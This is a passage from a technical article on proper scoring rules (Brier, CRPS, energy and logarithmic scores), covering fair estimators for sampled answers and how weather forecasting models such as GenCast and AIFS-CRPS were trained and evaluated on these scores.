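| 2 if they differ, 0 if not (Brier score) | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Absolute difference (CRPS) | 25.2 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 25.2 | 18 |
| Squared difference | 1512 | 756 | 756 | 756 | 1080 |

A benchmark that squares the error of each sampled answer therefore uses only the error term of a proper score and leaves out the credit for spread. Restoring that credit has the same effect as subtracting the sample variance, so the faithful sampler only ties with the constant answer 38. An evaluator who wants to reward the right spread also has to replace the squared difference with another distance.

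Several statisticians made the first mistake too in the 1990s, when they proposed a "predictive model choice criterion" that adds the variance of a model's predictions to the squared error of their mean. This sum is the expected squared error of a single draw from the model, and Gneiting and Raftery show that it is improper.

An exponent slightly below 2 is enough for strict propriety, but it gives the true distribution only a small advantage. At β = 1.9, the faithful sampler scores 502 and the constant 38 scores 534, about 6% more. At β = 1, the constant scores twice as much as the sampler.

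Kernel scores involve the same choice. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2w²), treats answers as similar if they lie within roughly w of each other. With w = 10, the sampler scores 0.21, the constant 20 scores 0.30 and the constant 38 scores 0.86, close to half of their Brier scores. With w = 100, on a scale from 0 to 100, the sampler scores 0.035 and the constant 38 scores 0.037. The kernel then treats nearly all answers as alike, and the score behaves almost like the squared error of the mean. Both versions are strictly proper, so an evaluator can't tell from strict propriety alone whether a score can separate the models in practice.

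### Near misses and rare events

| Score | What it needs | Do near misses count? | Cost of a wrong distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | probability (or density) of the outcome | no | Kullback-Leibler divergence |
| Brier | probabilities of all options | no | squared distance between probabilities |
| CRPS | draws or cumulative probabilities | yes | Cramér distance |
| Energy | draws | yes | half the energy distance |
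| Kernel | draws and a similarity function | depends on the kernel | half the squared maximum mean discrepancy |

A model that answers 21 with probability 0.7 and 79 with probability 0.3 gets the proportions right but is off by one in each answer. Its expected CRPS is 13.2, barely above the minimum. Its Brier score is 1.58, much worse than the 0.6 of the model that always answers 20, and its logarithmic score is infinite. For answers on a numerical scale, the CRPS seems to me the only sensible score of the three.

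If the options are political parties, however, there may be no meaningful distance between them, and it is then appropriate that the Brier score gives no credit for near misses. Ordered categories fall between these two cases, and for them scoringrules describes the ranked probability score, which applies the Brier score to cumulative probabilities. If the third of three categories occurs, a forecast that was certain of the second gets a penalty of 1, and one that was certain of the first gets a penalty of 2.

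The logarithmic score is also *local*: it depends only on the probability given to what happened. Suppose the outcome is 20 and a model gave it probability 0.5. The logarithmic score is 0.69 however the model distributed the remaining probability. The Brier score is 0.5 if the remainder all went to one other option and 0.375 if it was split evenly between two. The CRPS is 4.5 if the remainder all went to 38 and 15 if it all went to 80. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1979 theorem by José Bernardo that, under regularity conditions, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper score that uses only the probability or density at the outcome. Bernardo thought scientists' conclusions should be assessed in exactly this way, while atmospheric scientists have argued for scores that take distance into account.

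Locality is a problem when a model assigns a density to outcomes that take only certain values. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting challenge in which the logarithmic score encouraged contestants to put artificially high spikes of density on those values. Scores based on cumulative probabilities don't have this problem.

The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most clearly on rare events. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1% and a model assigns it 0.01%. This error adds about 0.0002 to the expected Brier penalty, the same as assigning 49.01% when the true probability is 50%. Under the logarithmic score, the first error adds 0.036 and the second adds 0.0002, so the penalty is about 180 times as large for the rare event.

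Every proper score for a yes-or-no event amounts to a weighted average over users who act when the forecast exceeds some threshold c, a representation that scoringrules attributes to Mark Schervish. The scores differ in how they weight these thresholds. The Brier score weights them all equally, while the logarithmic score gives them weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. A flood planner who acts at a probability of 1% therefore has good reason to prefer the logarithmic score. But its average becomes infinite if a single outcome occurs that was given zero probability, and a model known only through a few draws will often appear to have given the outcome zero probability.

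An evaluator can make the CRPS emphasise extremes by weighting its thresholds. To consider only values above 50, the evaluator replaces every lower draw or outcome with 50, then calculates the usual CRPS. The faithful sampler now scores 6.3 and both constants score 9. This version is proper but not strictly proper, because models that differ only below 50 get the same score.

The scores also differ when averaged over many questions, because the CRPS has the same units as the outcome. A question on a scale of 0 to 1000 can therefore outweigh a hundred questions on a scale of 0 to 1. Benchmarks often rescale scores to correct for this, for instance so that a reference forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such *skill scores* are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that, for the skill score based on the Brier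 score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

Landsgesell and colleagues fine-tuned TabPFN and TabICL with several proper scores and found that the score used for training changed how the models performed on the other scores. Training on a score did not necessarily produce the best result on that score.

### Errors in dependence

When outcomes have several components, a model can get each one right and still get their relationship wrong. Suppose the benchmark asks each respondent two questions, and 70% answer (20, 20) while 30% answer (80, 80). One model draws these pairs in the right proportions. Another draws each answer independently from the same 70/30 split, so 42% of its simulated people give different answers to the two questions.

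Scoring each question separately with the CRPS gives both models 12.6, so it does not penalise the error. The energy score of the pair penalises it modestly, rising 17% from 17.8 to 20.9. The expected logarithmic score doubles, from 0.61 to 1.22.

The energy score is only weakly sensitive to correlations. When a model has the right means and variances, the average *squared* distance between its draws and the outcomes doesn't depend on the correlations, and it is 3024 for both models here. With β = 1 the energy score uses the distance itself, so correlations affect it only through how much the distances vary from pair to pair.

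Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, showed that for normal distributions the energy score can rise only slightly when a forecast gets the correlations wrong. In the most extreme case they considered, the components are perfectly correlated but the forecaster treats them as independent. The expected score then rises by 7.4% in two dimensions and by less than 15% in any number of dimensions. They also simulated less extreme cases, with 1000 outcomes and 1000 draws per forecast. When the true correlation was 0.8 and the forecaster said 0.4, the score rose by less than 2%.

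They concluded that the score is much more sensitive to errors in the mean, and mentioned a factor of 50 relative to errors in the variance. That figure is hard to interpret because it compares the vertical scales of two graphs, one of which includes mean errors of ten standard deviations and more.

Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, object to using percentages because a small difference can still be easy to detect if the scores vary little from one forecast to the next. They repeated the two-dimensional simulation with 512 outcomes and 16,384 draws per forecast, and added a Diebold-Mariano test, which divides the average score difference by its standard error. They compared the energy score with the Dawid-Sebastiani score, which uses only means and covariances and is equivalent to the logarithmic score for normal distributions.

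When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast was 0.3, the energy score rose by 5% and the Dawid-Sebastiani score by about 175%, yet the two were almost equally good at detecting errors. With a true correlation of 0, the test statistic for both scores reached about 4 once the forecast correlation rose to 0.4. For negative correlations, it reached that level at −0.5 for the energy score and −0.4 for the Dawid-Sebastiani score. The objection to judging scores by percentage changes is therefore correct, but the test used two dimensions and thousands of draws, which are favourable conditions for detecting errors.

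Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, tested harder cases. They created 19 kinds of forecast error and made each just large enough for the logarithmic score to detect it 80% of the time with 30 outcomes. Errors in the mean and errors in correlation were therefore equally hard for that score to detect, unlike in Pinson and Tastu's comparison. The table gives the detection rates at the best number of draws, averaged over the number of variables. A score that responded only to chance would have a detection rate of 5%.

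| Score | Errors in the mean | Errors in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS, averaged over variables | 69–84% | 8–9% |
| Energy score | 62–83% | 11–27% |
| Variogram score | 10–69% | 11–32% |
| Dawid-Sebastiani score | 29–81% | 29–52% |

The energy score nearly matches the logarithmic score on means but falls far short of it on correlations. The Dawid-Sebastiani score does better on correlations, partly because the simulated data were normal, as that score assumes. No score in the table detected a missing or extra cluster of outcomes more than 13% of the time.

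The energy score can still detect missing dependence when that dependence is strong. Marcotte and colleagues also fitted a model to solar-power data with 9,864 variables, treated it as the truth, and damaged its forecasts in several ways. With 30 outcomes and 100 draws, the energy score detected the removal of all correlations every time, but detected a constant added to every variable only 19% of the time. The CRPS detected the missing correlations 5% of the time and the added constant every time. The researchers were surprised by the energy score's success and suggested that the missing correlations may have been easy to detect. They could not match the sizes of the errors here, so the experiment doesn't overturn the benchmark's ranking.

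The *variogram score* in the table is a common supplement. For each pair of variables, it usually compares the observed absolute difference, or its square root, with its expected value under the model. Adding the same number to every variable leaves these differences unchanged, which explains why the score detected a shift in all the means of a normal distribution only 10% of the time. The score is proper but not strictly proper. Adding it to the energy score gives a strictly proper total that puts more weight on dependence between variables.

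Ziel and Berk propose a different remedy, which is to multiply a score for the individual variables by a score for their *copula*, the part of a joint distribution that describes only how the variables depend on each other. This combined score raised the percentage differences in their first simulation, but the plain energy score still had larger test statistics.

An evaluator can also check whether a score responds to dependence between variables in the data at hand. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026) keeps each variable's predicted variance, sets the learned correlations to zero, and rescores the forecasts with the logarithmic, energy and variogram scores. If a score hardly changes without the correlations, a good result on it is little evidence that the model learned them.

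## How many samples does a proper score need?

Two independent draws per question are enough for an unbiased estimate (one that is right on average) of the Brier score, the CRPS, the energy score or a kernel score. One draw is never enough for a strictly proper score, and no fixed number is enough for the logarithmic score.

### One draw is never enough

Suppose an evaluator scores each answer on its own. Let h(x) be the expected score of answer x, averaged over everything else that is random, such as which respondent the benchmark picked. If the model gives answer x with probability p(x), its expected score is

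Σ p(x) h(x), summed over all answers x.

When a score uses only one sample, its expected value is an average over the possible answers, weighted by the model's probabilities. As with squared error, this means that always giving the same answer, if it is the best-scoring one, does at least as well as sampling faithfully.

The argument doesn't depend on how the evaluator arrives at h, so it covers squared error, exact-match accuracy, and ratings from a human or language model that judges one answer at a time. If each rating depends only on the answer being judged, some single answer has the highest average rating and no mixture of answers can beat it, even if the judge knows that 70% of people answer 20 and 30% answer 80. Comparing each answer with the answers of a thousand respondents instead of one changes h but leaves the expected score linear.

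A score could still be proper without being strictly proper if the true distribution always tied for the best expected score. Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, shows that with one draw only trivial scores meet even this condition. In the survey example, the faithful sampler gives both 20 and 80, so it can tie for the best only if both answers have the same expected score. If a share q of the population answers 80, the expected squared error is 3600q for the answer 20 and 3600(1 − q) for the answer 80, which are equal only when q is one half. For the two answers to tie at every q, they would need the same score whatever the respondent said, so the score would not depend on the model's answer.

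### What a fixed number of draws can measure

*Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models* (Frongillo, Kimpara and Waggoner, 2022) shows which expected scores an evaluator can estimate without bias when the model is a black box that only produces draws. For a finite set of possible answers, these are exactly the scores that are polynomials in the model's probabilities, and the polynomial's degree is the smallest number of draws that suffices. The expected score must also be a polynomial in the true probabilities, and its degree in those is the smallest number of observed outcomes that suffices.

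One half of the proof bounds the degree of the expected score as a polynomial in the answer probabilities. Two independent draws give answer a and then answer b with probability p(a)p(b). Whatever number the evaluator assigns to each pair of answers, the expected score is a weighted sum of these products, so its degree is at most two. With n draws the degree is at most n, and with one draw the expected score is linear.

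For the other half, the evaluator needs to estimate each power of a probability. The share of pairs of draws in which both answers are a is an unbiased estimate of p(a)². Likewise, the share of groups of k draws in which every answer is a is an unbiased estimate of p(a)ᵏ. If 20 comes up twice in three draws, one of the three pairs consists of two 20s, so the estimate of p(20)² is 1/3.

If q(x) is the true probability of answer x, the expected Brier score is

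1 − 2 Σ p(x)q(x) + Σ p(x)².

The squares make the degree two in the model's probabilities, but the true probabilities appear only to the first power. Two draws and one outcome are therefore enough, and the resulting score is simple:

- 0 if at least one draw matches the outcome
- 1 if neither matches and the two draws differ
- 2 if neither matches and the two draws are the same

The faithful sampler misses with both draws on 21% of the survey questions. The two draws are the same in those cases, so its expected score is 2 × 0.21 = 0.42, as it should be. The model that always answers 20 misses with both draws on 30% of the questions, so its expected score is 0.6.

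This estimator only checks whether answers are equal, so it works however many possible answers there are. Frongillo and colleagues find it "somewhat remarkable" that a handful of observations can suffice even when the possible answers are all the sentences up to a certain length. But an unbiased score can still be useless in practice, because two long sentences are almost never identical. Nearly every model would score 1 on nearly every question, and an evaluator would need a huge number of questions to tell the models apart.

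The CRPS and the energy score also need two draws and one outcome, because they use the distance from a draw to the outcome and the distance between two draws. A score based on the fourth power of the errors in the probabilities would need four draws.

One outcome per question is enough to rank models, but not to measure how far the best one is from perfect. The squared distance between the model's probabilities and the true probabilities q(x) contains the term Σ q(x)², which takes two outcomes for the same question to estimate. An expected Brier score of 0.42, for example, could come from a perfect model of a divided population or a poor model of a population that largely agrees.

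### The logarithmic score

The expected logarithmic score is not a polynomial. If a model gives the outcome probability p, the score −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero, while any polynomial in p stays bounded. So no fixed number of draws is enough.

Counting frequencies doesn't solve this problem. Even with ten draws, the faithful sampler misses the respondent's answer on about 0.8% of the survey questions, and one miss makes the average score infinite.

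Frongillo and colleagues found a way out by making the number of draws random. The logarithm has the series

−ln p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

and estimating its k-th term takes k draws, so the evaluator can't set an upper limit in advance. Suppose the evaluator takes the number of draws from a Poisson distribution with mean α, and T of the draws miss the outcome. Then T also has a Poisson distribution, with mean α(1 − p), and

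T(T − 1)…(T − k + 1) / α^k

is an unbiased estimate of (1 − p)^k. Dividing each term by k and adding them up gives an unbiased estimate of the logarithmic score. For any actual set of draws the sum is finite, because every term with k greater than T is zero.

They leave the variance of their scores to future work, but it is a serious problem for this score. With α = 2, three misses give a score of 2.5 and ten misses give about 3,400. Ten misses are rare, but the score grows so fast with T that its variance is infinite unless the model is certain of the outcome. A benchmark average would therefore be very erratic.

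Their general definition also allows stopping rules that depend on the draws so far, and one such rule works much better here. The evaluator keeps drawing until the model produces the respondent's answer. If this takes K draws, the score is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K − 1), or zero if the first draw matches. The sum includes the term 1/k exactly when the first k draws all miss, which has probability (1 − p)^k, so the expected score is exactly the series above. Statisticians call this method inverse binomial sampling. The score's standard deviation on a question with a given outcome never exceeds 1.3 nats.

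In the survey example, the faithful sampler needs two draws per question on average under this rule. The evaluator would never stop drawing from the model that always answers 38, which is consistent with that model's infinite logarithmic score.

The impossibility result also assumes that the evaluator knows nothing about the shape of the model's distribution. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) corrects the logarithmic score, also called the Ignorance score, for a fixed number of draws from a normal distribution, but the correction is biased for other distributions. *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score* (2024) does the same for multivariate normal forecasts. Its correction worked very well even with 12 draws, although the uncorrected scores for 12 and 100 draws differed greatly.

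### Why observed frequencies reward too little spread

The obvious way to score a few draws is to treat them as the model's whole distribution and put their frequencies into the formula for a proper score. This *plug-in estimator* generally isn't proper. Frongillo and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.1. The evaluator knows this, flips the model's coin n times, and takes the squared distance between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities. If the model's coin has probability p of heads, the expected score is

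2(p − 0.1)² + 2p(1 − p)/n.

The first term is the distance the evaluator wants to measure. The second comes from the randomness of the observed frequency, and a model can reduce it by making its coin less random, so the best p is always below 0.1. Setting the derivative to zero gives p = (0.1n − 0.5)/(n − 1), or zero if this is negative. With up to five flips, the model does best if its coin never lands heads. The best p is 5.6% with ten flips and 9.6% with a hundred.

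The CRPS has the same problem. For draws x₁ to x_M and outcome y, the plug-in version is

(1/M) Σ |x_i − y| − (1/2M²) Σ Σ |x_i − x_j|.

The double sum includes the distance from each draw to itself, which is always zero, so the score rewards spread too little. According to the *Ensemble forecasts* page of the scoringrules documentation, this raises the expected score by the average distance between two independent draws, divided by 2M. The same formula holds for the energy score and other kernel scores built from a distance.

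In the survey example, two draws from the faithful sampler differ by 25.2 on average, so its expected plug-in CRPS with M samples is 12.6 + 12.6/M instead of 12.6. The model that always answers 20 has no spread, so it scores 18 for any M.

| Draws per question | Faithful sampler, plug-in CRPS | Always 20 | Share of 80s that scores best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.2 | 18 | 0% |
| 2 | 18.9 | 18 | 10% |
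| 3 | 16.8 | 18 | 20% |
| 10 | 13.9 | 18 | 28% |
| 100 | 12.7 | 18 | 29.8% |

With two draws, the faithful sampler scores worse than the model that always gives the most common answer. With three draws it scores better than that model, but a model that gives the answer 80 only 20% of the time scores even better, at 16.4.

Ferro calculated the effect for normal distributions. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, a model gets the best plug-in CRPS when its own standard deviation is 0.38 with two draws, 0.63 with four and 0.79 with eight.

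The bias doesn't always change a ranking. Ferro also compared two seasonal rainfall forecasts, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and Météo-France. Their plug-in scores were 51 and 42 mm per month, and their corrected scores were 49 and 39, so the French forecast scored better with or without the correction. The bias is fairly unlikely to change the ranking of two ensembles that both have some spread. It is much more likely to do so when a sampler with two or three draws is compared with a constant answer, because it affects only the sampler's score.

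### Fair scores

Ferro calls a score for a set of draws *fair* if its expected value, averaged over both the draws and the outcome, is best when the draws come from the true distribution. To make the CRPS fair for M draws, it is enough to divide the double sum of distances between draws by 2M(M − 1) instead of 2M², which excludes each draw's distance to itself from the average. The expected score over the draws then equals the CRPS of the model's full distribution. The faithful sampler scores 12.6 on average for any M ≥ 2.

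With two draws, the fair CRPS is the average distance from the draws to the outcome minus half the distance between the two draws. In the survey example, this is 0 if either draw matches the respondent and 60 if both miss. Both miss with probability 0.21, so the faithful sampler's expected score is 0.21 × 60 = 12.6.

Ferro shows that a fair score for yes-or-no events has to treat a set of draws with a single wrong member as if it were perfect, which is why one match counts as much as two. If the score penalised a single wrong draw at all, a model could improve its expected score on a sufficiently rare event by never predicting it.

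Two draws per question are enough to make the score fair, but they leave it noisy. The true difference in CRPS between the faithful sampler and the model that always answers 20 is 5.4. For this difference to equal two standard errors, an evaluator needs about 103 questions like this one with two draws each, 47 with ten draws each, or 37 with unlimited draws. If questions are plentiful, two draws each is more efficient, since it takes 206 draws in total rather than 470 with ten each. More draws per question are worthwhile when each question requires an expensive survey.

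A fair score can leave one ensemble member unconstrained, which is a problem when developers use the score to train a model. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) trained a machine-learned weather model at ECMWF on small ensembles of two or four forecasts. They point out that if every member but one equals the observed value, the fair CRPS doesn't depend on the remaining member. Suppose the observed temperature is 20 degrees and three of four members forecast exactly that. The score is zero whether the fourth forecasts 25 degrees or 250.

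The expected score still penalises a model that often produces 250 degrees, because the other three members are usually not exactly right. But on that training example the model gets no signal to correct the stray forecast. Exact ties also become more likely when the computer stores numbers at low precision, as is common in machine learning.

Their remedy is the *almost fair* CRPS, a weighted average of 95% fair CRPS and 5% plug-in CRPS. The plug-in part gives the stray member a small penalty that grows with its distance from the outcome, but it also makes the score slightly favour too little spread. With two draws in the survey example, the best share of 80s would be 29.5% instead of 30%. ECMWF researchers Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield still used the 95% weight in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026), which compared the almost fair CRPS with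 other training scores.

### What goes wrong without independence

The fair estimators assume that the draws are independent, given the model and its input. The draws can all respond to the same prompt or start from the same weather observations, but one draw must not influence another.

Suppose a model in the survey example coordinates its two answers so that they are always 0 and 100. Every respondent's answer lies between them, so the average distance to the outcome is 50. The fair CRPS subtracts half the distance between the model's answers, which is also 50, so the score is zero on every question. The model gets this perfect score without using any information about the population, while the faithful sampler gets 12.6. Two independent draws couldn't do this, because they would sometimes land on the same side of the respondent's answer.

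Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, found a milder version of this in a real forecasting system. Post-processing methods correct a weather model's systematic errors after it has run. One recent method uses a transformer, the architecture behind language models, to adjust each member of an ensemble based on all the others. Roberts trained it on ECMWF forecasts of weekly temperature, using the fair CRPS as the training score.

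With nine ensemble members, the method seemed to work slightly better than an alternative that processes each member separately. But the spread of its ensembles was about 20% larger than the typical error of their mean, when the two should be equal. With three members, the fair CRPS looked much better still, but the spread rose to 2.8 times the error, and both were about ten times as large as in the raw forecasts.

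Roberts then applied the method trained on nine members to ensembles of 100. It had appeared to improve the nine-member forecasts for weeks two to six when they were judged on departures from the usual temperature for the time of year. With 100 members, this gain disappeared and the corrected forecasts seemed worse than the uncorrected ones, although that test had only 24 start dates. The alternative method, which kept the members separate, gave nearly the same results whether Roberts trained it on three members or nine.

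A simpler calculation in the same paper shows the mechanism, using a three-member ensemble that is already perfectly reliable. A correction may rescale the ensemble mean and each member's distance from it. The correction with the best fair CRPS shrinks the mean by a quarter and multiplies the distances by 2.37. This lowers the expected score from 0.564, the value for the true distribution, to 0.446, although the forecasts are much worse. With two members, no correction is best, because moving them further apart always improves the score, as it does for the answers 0 and 100.

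Going back to the plug-in CRPS doesn't solve the problem. In the same example, its best correction keeps the spread in line with the error of the mean but leaves the forecasts with only 69% of the variance of the outcomes.

A different score can sometimes account for dependence between draws. Ferro gives a fair version of the Brier score for draws with a constant correlation, provided that the evaluator knows the correlation beforehand. Estimating the correlation from the same draws makes the score unfair. Ferro also shows that no useful fair score exists for some other kinds of dependence, such as perfect dependence, where the evaluator effectively has only one draw.

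### Separate calls and written lists

The simplest way to get independent draws from a language model is to send the same prompt in separate calls, each with fresh randomness and no access to the other answers. If a fixed random seed makes every call return the same answer, the draws are not independent.

Ten answers listed in one reply are not independent draws, because the model generates each one from a distribution that depends on all the text before it, including the earlier answers. The listed answers could therefore be more varied or more repetitive than answers from separate calls, and more variety is particularly likely if the prompt asks for different answers. The fair CRPS would give a perfect score to a reply that listed only 0 and 100.

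The same problem arises with human forecasters if they can choose which values to submit. Ferro notes that no score can induce them to submit a random sample. A forecaster can work out which set of values has the best expected score under their beliefs and submit that set instead.

Zawadzki and Lahaie (2015), in *Nonparametric Scoring Rules*, proposed asking forecasters for samples because few people can write down a complicated probability distribution over a continuous quantity. They score the submitted values with a plug-in kernel score. Under this score, random sampling is only approximately the best strategy, but they prove that the possible gain from choosing values more cleverly becomes small as the sample grows. Each extra value also tends to improve the score, so they suggest charging a small fee per value to stop forecasters from submitting endless samples. *Sample Elicitation*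 (2019) considers a harder version, in which the evaluator may have only other people's samples for comparison.

The plug-in score is appropriate here because the submitted values are the forecast. The scoringrules library uses it by default for a similar reason, since decision-makers usually have only the values and not the distribution they came from. Ferro cites Jochen Bröcker's result that the best M values to submit under the plug-in CRPS are evenly spaced quantiles of the forecaster's distribution, at levels 1/(2M), 3/(2M) and so on. With two values in the survey example, these are 20 and 80, which score 15 whatever the respondent says, compared with an average of 18.9 for two random draws.

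With ten values, the best list contains seven 20s and three 80s. Its frequencies match the population, so its expected plug-in CRPS is 12.6, the same as that of the true distribution. An evaluator can therefore score a list fairly by treating it as the model's stated distribution, and use the fair estimator only for separate calls.

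## What happened when weather and cell-biology benchmarks looked beyond squared error?

Weather forecasters moved away from squared error partly because the models that minimised it produced blurred maps. Researchers who predict how cells respond to genetic changes met a problem that looks the same but has a different cause. A model that always predicts the average does well on their benchmarks. These benchmarks mostly compare averages over many cells, so they don't penalise a model for variation between cells.

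### The double penalty

Suppose a storm raises the wind by 30 units at one point on a map, and a forecast puts the same storm at the neighbouring point. The forecast is wrong by 30 units at both points, so its total squared error is 30² + 30² = 1800. A forecast with no storm is wrong only where the storm happened, so its total is 900. Meteorologists call the extra error from misplacing the storm the *double penalty*.

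If the storm is equally likely to hit any of k points, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error raises the wind by 30/k units at each of them. That is 15 units with two possible points, 3 with ten and 0.3 with a hundred, where the storm almost disappears from the forecast. The range of possible positions grows with the lead time (how far ahead the forecast is for), so a model trained on squared error produces smoother and weaker weather at longer lead times. Lang and colleagues, who built AIFS-CRPS at ECMWF, give this as the reason the first machine-learned weather models lost detail.

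With ten possible points, a faithful sampler puts the storm in the wrong place nine times in ten, so its expected squared error is 1620. This is twice the blurred map's error of 810, consistent with the factor of two for faithful samples.

Blurring also distorts quantities that users calculate from the forecast, such as wind speed. If the wind is equally likely to blow from the east or the west at 10 metres per second, the average wind is zero, although the speed is 10 metres per second in either case. In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) found a large negative bias of this kind in the wind speeds of GraphCast, a leading model trained on squared error.

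### From one forecast to many samples

GenCast, which Price and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, produces samples instead. It is a diffusion model that uses the two previous states of the atmosphere to refine random noise, step by step, into a possible state 12 hours ahead. Thirty of these predictions in a row make a 15-day forecast, and repeating the process with new noise produces a different forecast.

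Diffusion models also learn by minimising a squared error, but that error measures how well the network removes noise from a partly noisy state. The network learns an average at each noise level. If it learns these averages well enough, the many small refinement steps produce a draw from the full distribution.

Price and colleagues compared forecasts for the day Typhoon Hagibis reached Japan in October 2019. They used the power spectrum, which shows how much a map varies at each spatial scale. GenCast's samples had about as much fine detail as the reference data, whether the forecast started one day or 15 days earlier. The average of its 50 samples and GraphCast's single forecast were both blurred, more so at 15 days than at one.

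The main benchmark covered 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. GenCast had a significantly better CRPS than ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, on 97.4% of them. The researchers also built an ensemble from GraphCast by starting it from slightly different conditions. It beat ENS on only 27% of the combinations, and its spread was consistently too small.

GenCast also did well on squared error when its samples were averaged first. Its ensemble mean had a root-mean-square error (RMSE) equal to or lower than that of ENS on 96% of targets, and significantly lower on 82%.

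GenCast's individual ensemble members would score much worse on squared error than the ensemble mean, because their error also includes their variance around that mean. Forecasters check this variance with the *spread/skill ratio*, which divides the typical distance of members from the mean by the typical error of the mean, with a small correction for ensemble size. A reliable ensemble has a ratio of 1, and GenCast's was usually close to that. With 50 members and a ratio of 1, a single member has 1.96 times the squared error of the ensemble mean, so its RMSE is 40% higher.

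With a ratio of 0.8, the factor is only about 1.6. A leaderboard that scored single members by squared error would therefore rank an overconfident ensemble above a reliable one with an equally accurate mean, and would probably rank GraphCast's blurred forecasts above GenCast's realistic ones.

The CRPS can also favour too little spread if the benchmark ignores uncertainty about the outcome. Weather centres score forecasts against an *analysis*, their best estimate of the state of the atmosphere, and treat it as exact. Price and colleagues point out that, as the lead time approaches zero, an ensemble scores best when all its members equal the analysis, even though nobody knows the true state that precisely.

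### Training on the CRPS

A model trained directly on the CRPS learns to turn a starting state and random noise straight into a sample, so each forecast step takes one pass through the model instead of the many refinement steps a diffusion model needs.

AIFS-CRPS has largely the same architecture as an earlier ECMWF model trained on squared error, so comparing the two is a fairly clean test of the training loss. The earlier model's forecasts lost fine detail as the lead time grew. Lang and colleagues found no visible blurring in the AIFS-CRPS ensemble members, even ten days ahead.

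Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *FourCastNet 3*, trained a model at NVIDIA on the CRPS plus a second term for spatial detail. It nearly matched GenCast's skill and produced a 15-day forecast in one minute, compared with GenCast's eight, though on different hardware. They also found that forecasts from GenCast and AIFS-CRPS could build up too much fine-scale variation over time, which made them sharp but unrealistic, the opposite error from the blurred models.

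*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest of these systems, which Google released in September 2026. The system makes a new 64-member forecast every hour and predicts surface weather on a 0.1-degree grid (about 11 km). For temperatures at weather stations left out of training, its CRPS was up to 40% better than that of ENS at short lead times.

| Model | Trained on | CRPS compared with earlier systems | Spread |
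|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | removing noise (diffusion) | better than ENS on 97.4% of targets | usually about right |
| AIFS-CRPS | CRPS | 5–20% better than ENS for most upper-air variables | too large outside the tropics for some variables |
| FourCastNet 3 | CRPS at each point and for spatial detail | better than ENS, close to GenCast | close to right |
| WeatherNext 3 | CRPS | about 5% better than WeatherNext 2 on upper-level variables | too small for cyclone strength and size |

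Rasp and colleagues equate that 5% with about six hours of extra lead time at the same skill. They also compared WeatherNext 3 with the current version of ECMWF's CRPS-trained ensemble in July and August 2026. WeatherNext 3 was about 10% better on upper-level variables in the first forecast week, but the test lasted only six weeks.

The last column of the table is harder to explain, because a strictly proper score should reward the right spread. Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, trained one architecture in three ways to isolate the effect of the training method: as a diffusion model, with stochastic interpolants (a related method), and on the CRPS. All three beat ENS on most variables. The interpolant version also beat GenCast for about the first week, on both CRPS and the RMSE of the ensemble mean. The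 CRPS version was by far the fastest, at 3.3 seconds per step against 88 for diffusion, but its spread was too small.

Kossaifi and colleagues suggest that the error term of the CRPS dominates training and that the term that rewards spread gives a weaker signal. If so, the problem is in the optimisation rather than the score, because they used the fair two-draw version, which has no bias towards small spread. Rasp and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that a model matches its spread to its errors on the training data, which are smaller than its errors on new weather.

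Their remedy is to switch off random parts of the network. During training, all members of an ensemble lose the same parts, so the model can't use the missing parts to create spread. When it makes real forecasts, each member loses different parts, which adds the spread that training left out.

Training on the CRPS doesn't always leave the spread too small, since AIFS-CRPS has excess spread. Lang and colleagues think this probably comes from the starting conditions, which they borrowed from ENS. ECMWF deliberately exaggerates the differences between those conditions to make the physics-based ensemble reliable, and a more accurate model likely doesn't need the exaggeration.

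### What a score at each grid point misses

All of these CRPS results come from scoring each grid point separately and averaging. As with the pair of survey questions, errors in how the points vary together don't affect this average. Bonev and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which shuffling the members of a perfect ensemble independently at every point produces physically impossible maps whose CRPS is still optimal.

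Suppose 30 mm of rain will fall in one of two neighbouring valleys, each with probability one half. A correct ensemble puts all the rain in the first valley in half of its members and all of it in the second valley in the other half. The same values can be rearranged so that half the members have 30 mm in both valleys and half have none in either. In each valley, half of the members still predict 30 mm, so the CRPS is 7.5 for both ensembles. But the total rainfall is certain to be 30 mm, and each member of the rearranged ensemble predicts either 60 mm or none. The CRPS for the total is 0 for the correct ensemble and 15 for the rearranged one.

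Scoring totals, averages or maxima over a region in this way gives a *pooled* CRPS. Price and colleagues calculated it for circular regions 120 to 3,828 km in size. GenCast beat ENS on 98.1% of regional-average targets and 97.6% of regional-maximum targets. The ensemble built from GraphCast beat ENS on 23.9% of the averages and 7.0% of the maxima, as expected of a model that smooths away peaks. Pooled scores matter because floods depend on the rain over a whole river basin, and grid operators care about the combined output of many wind farms.

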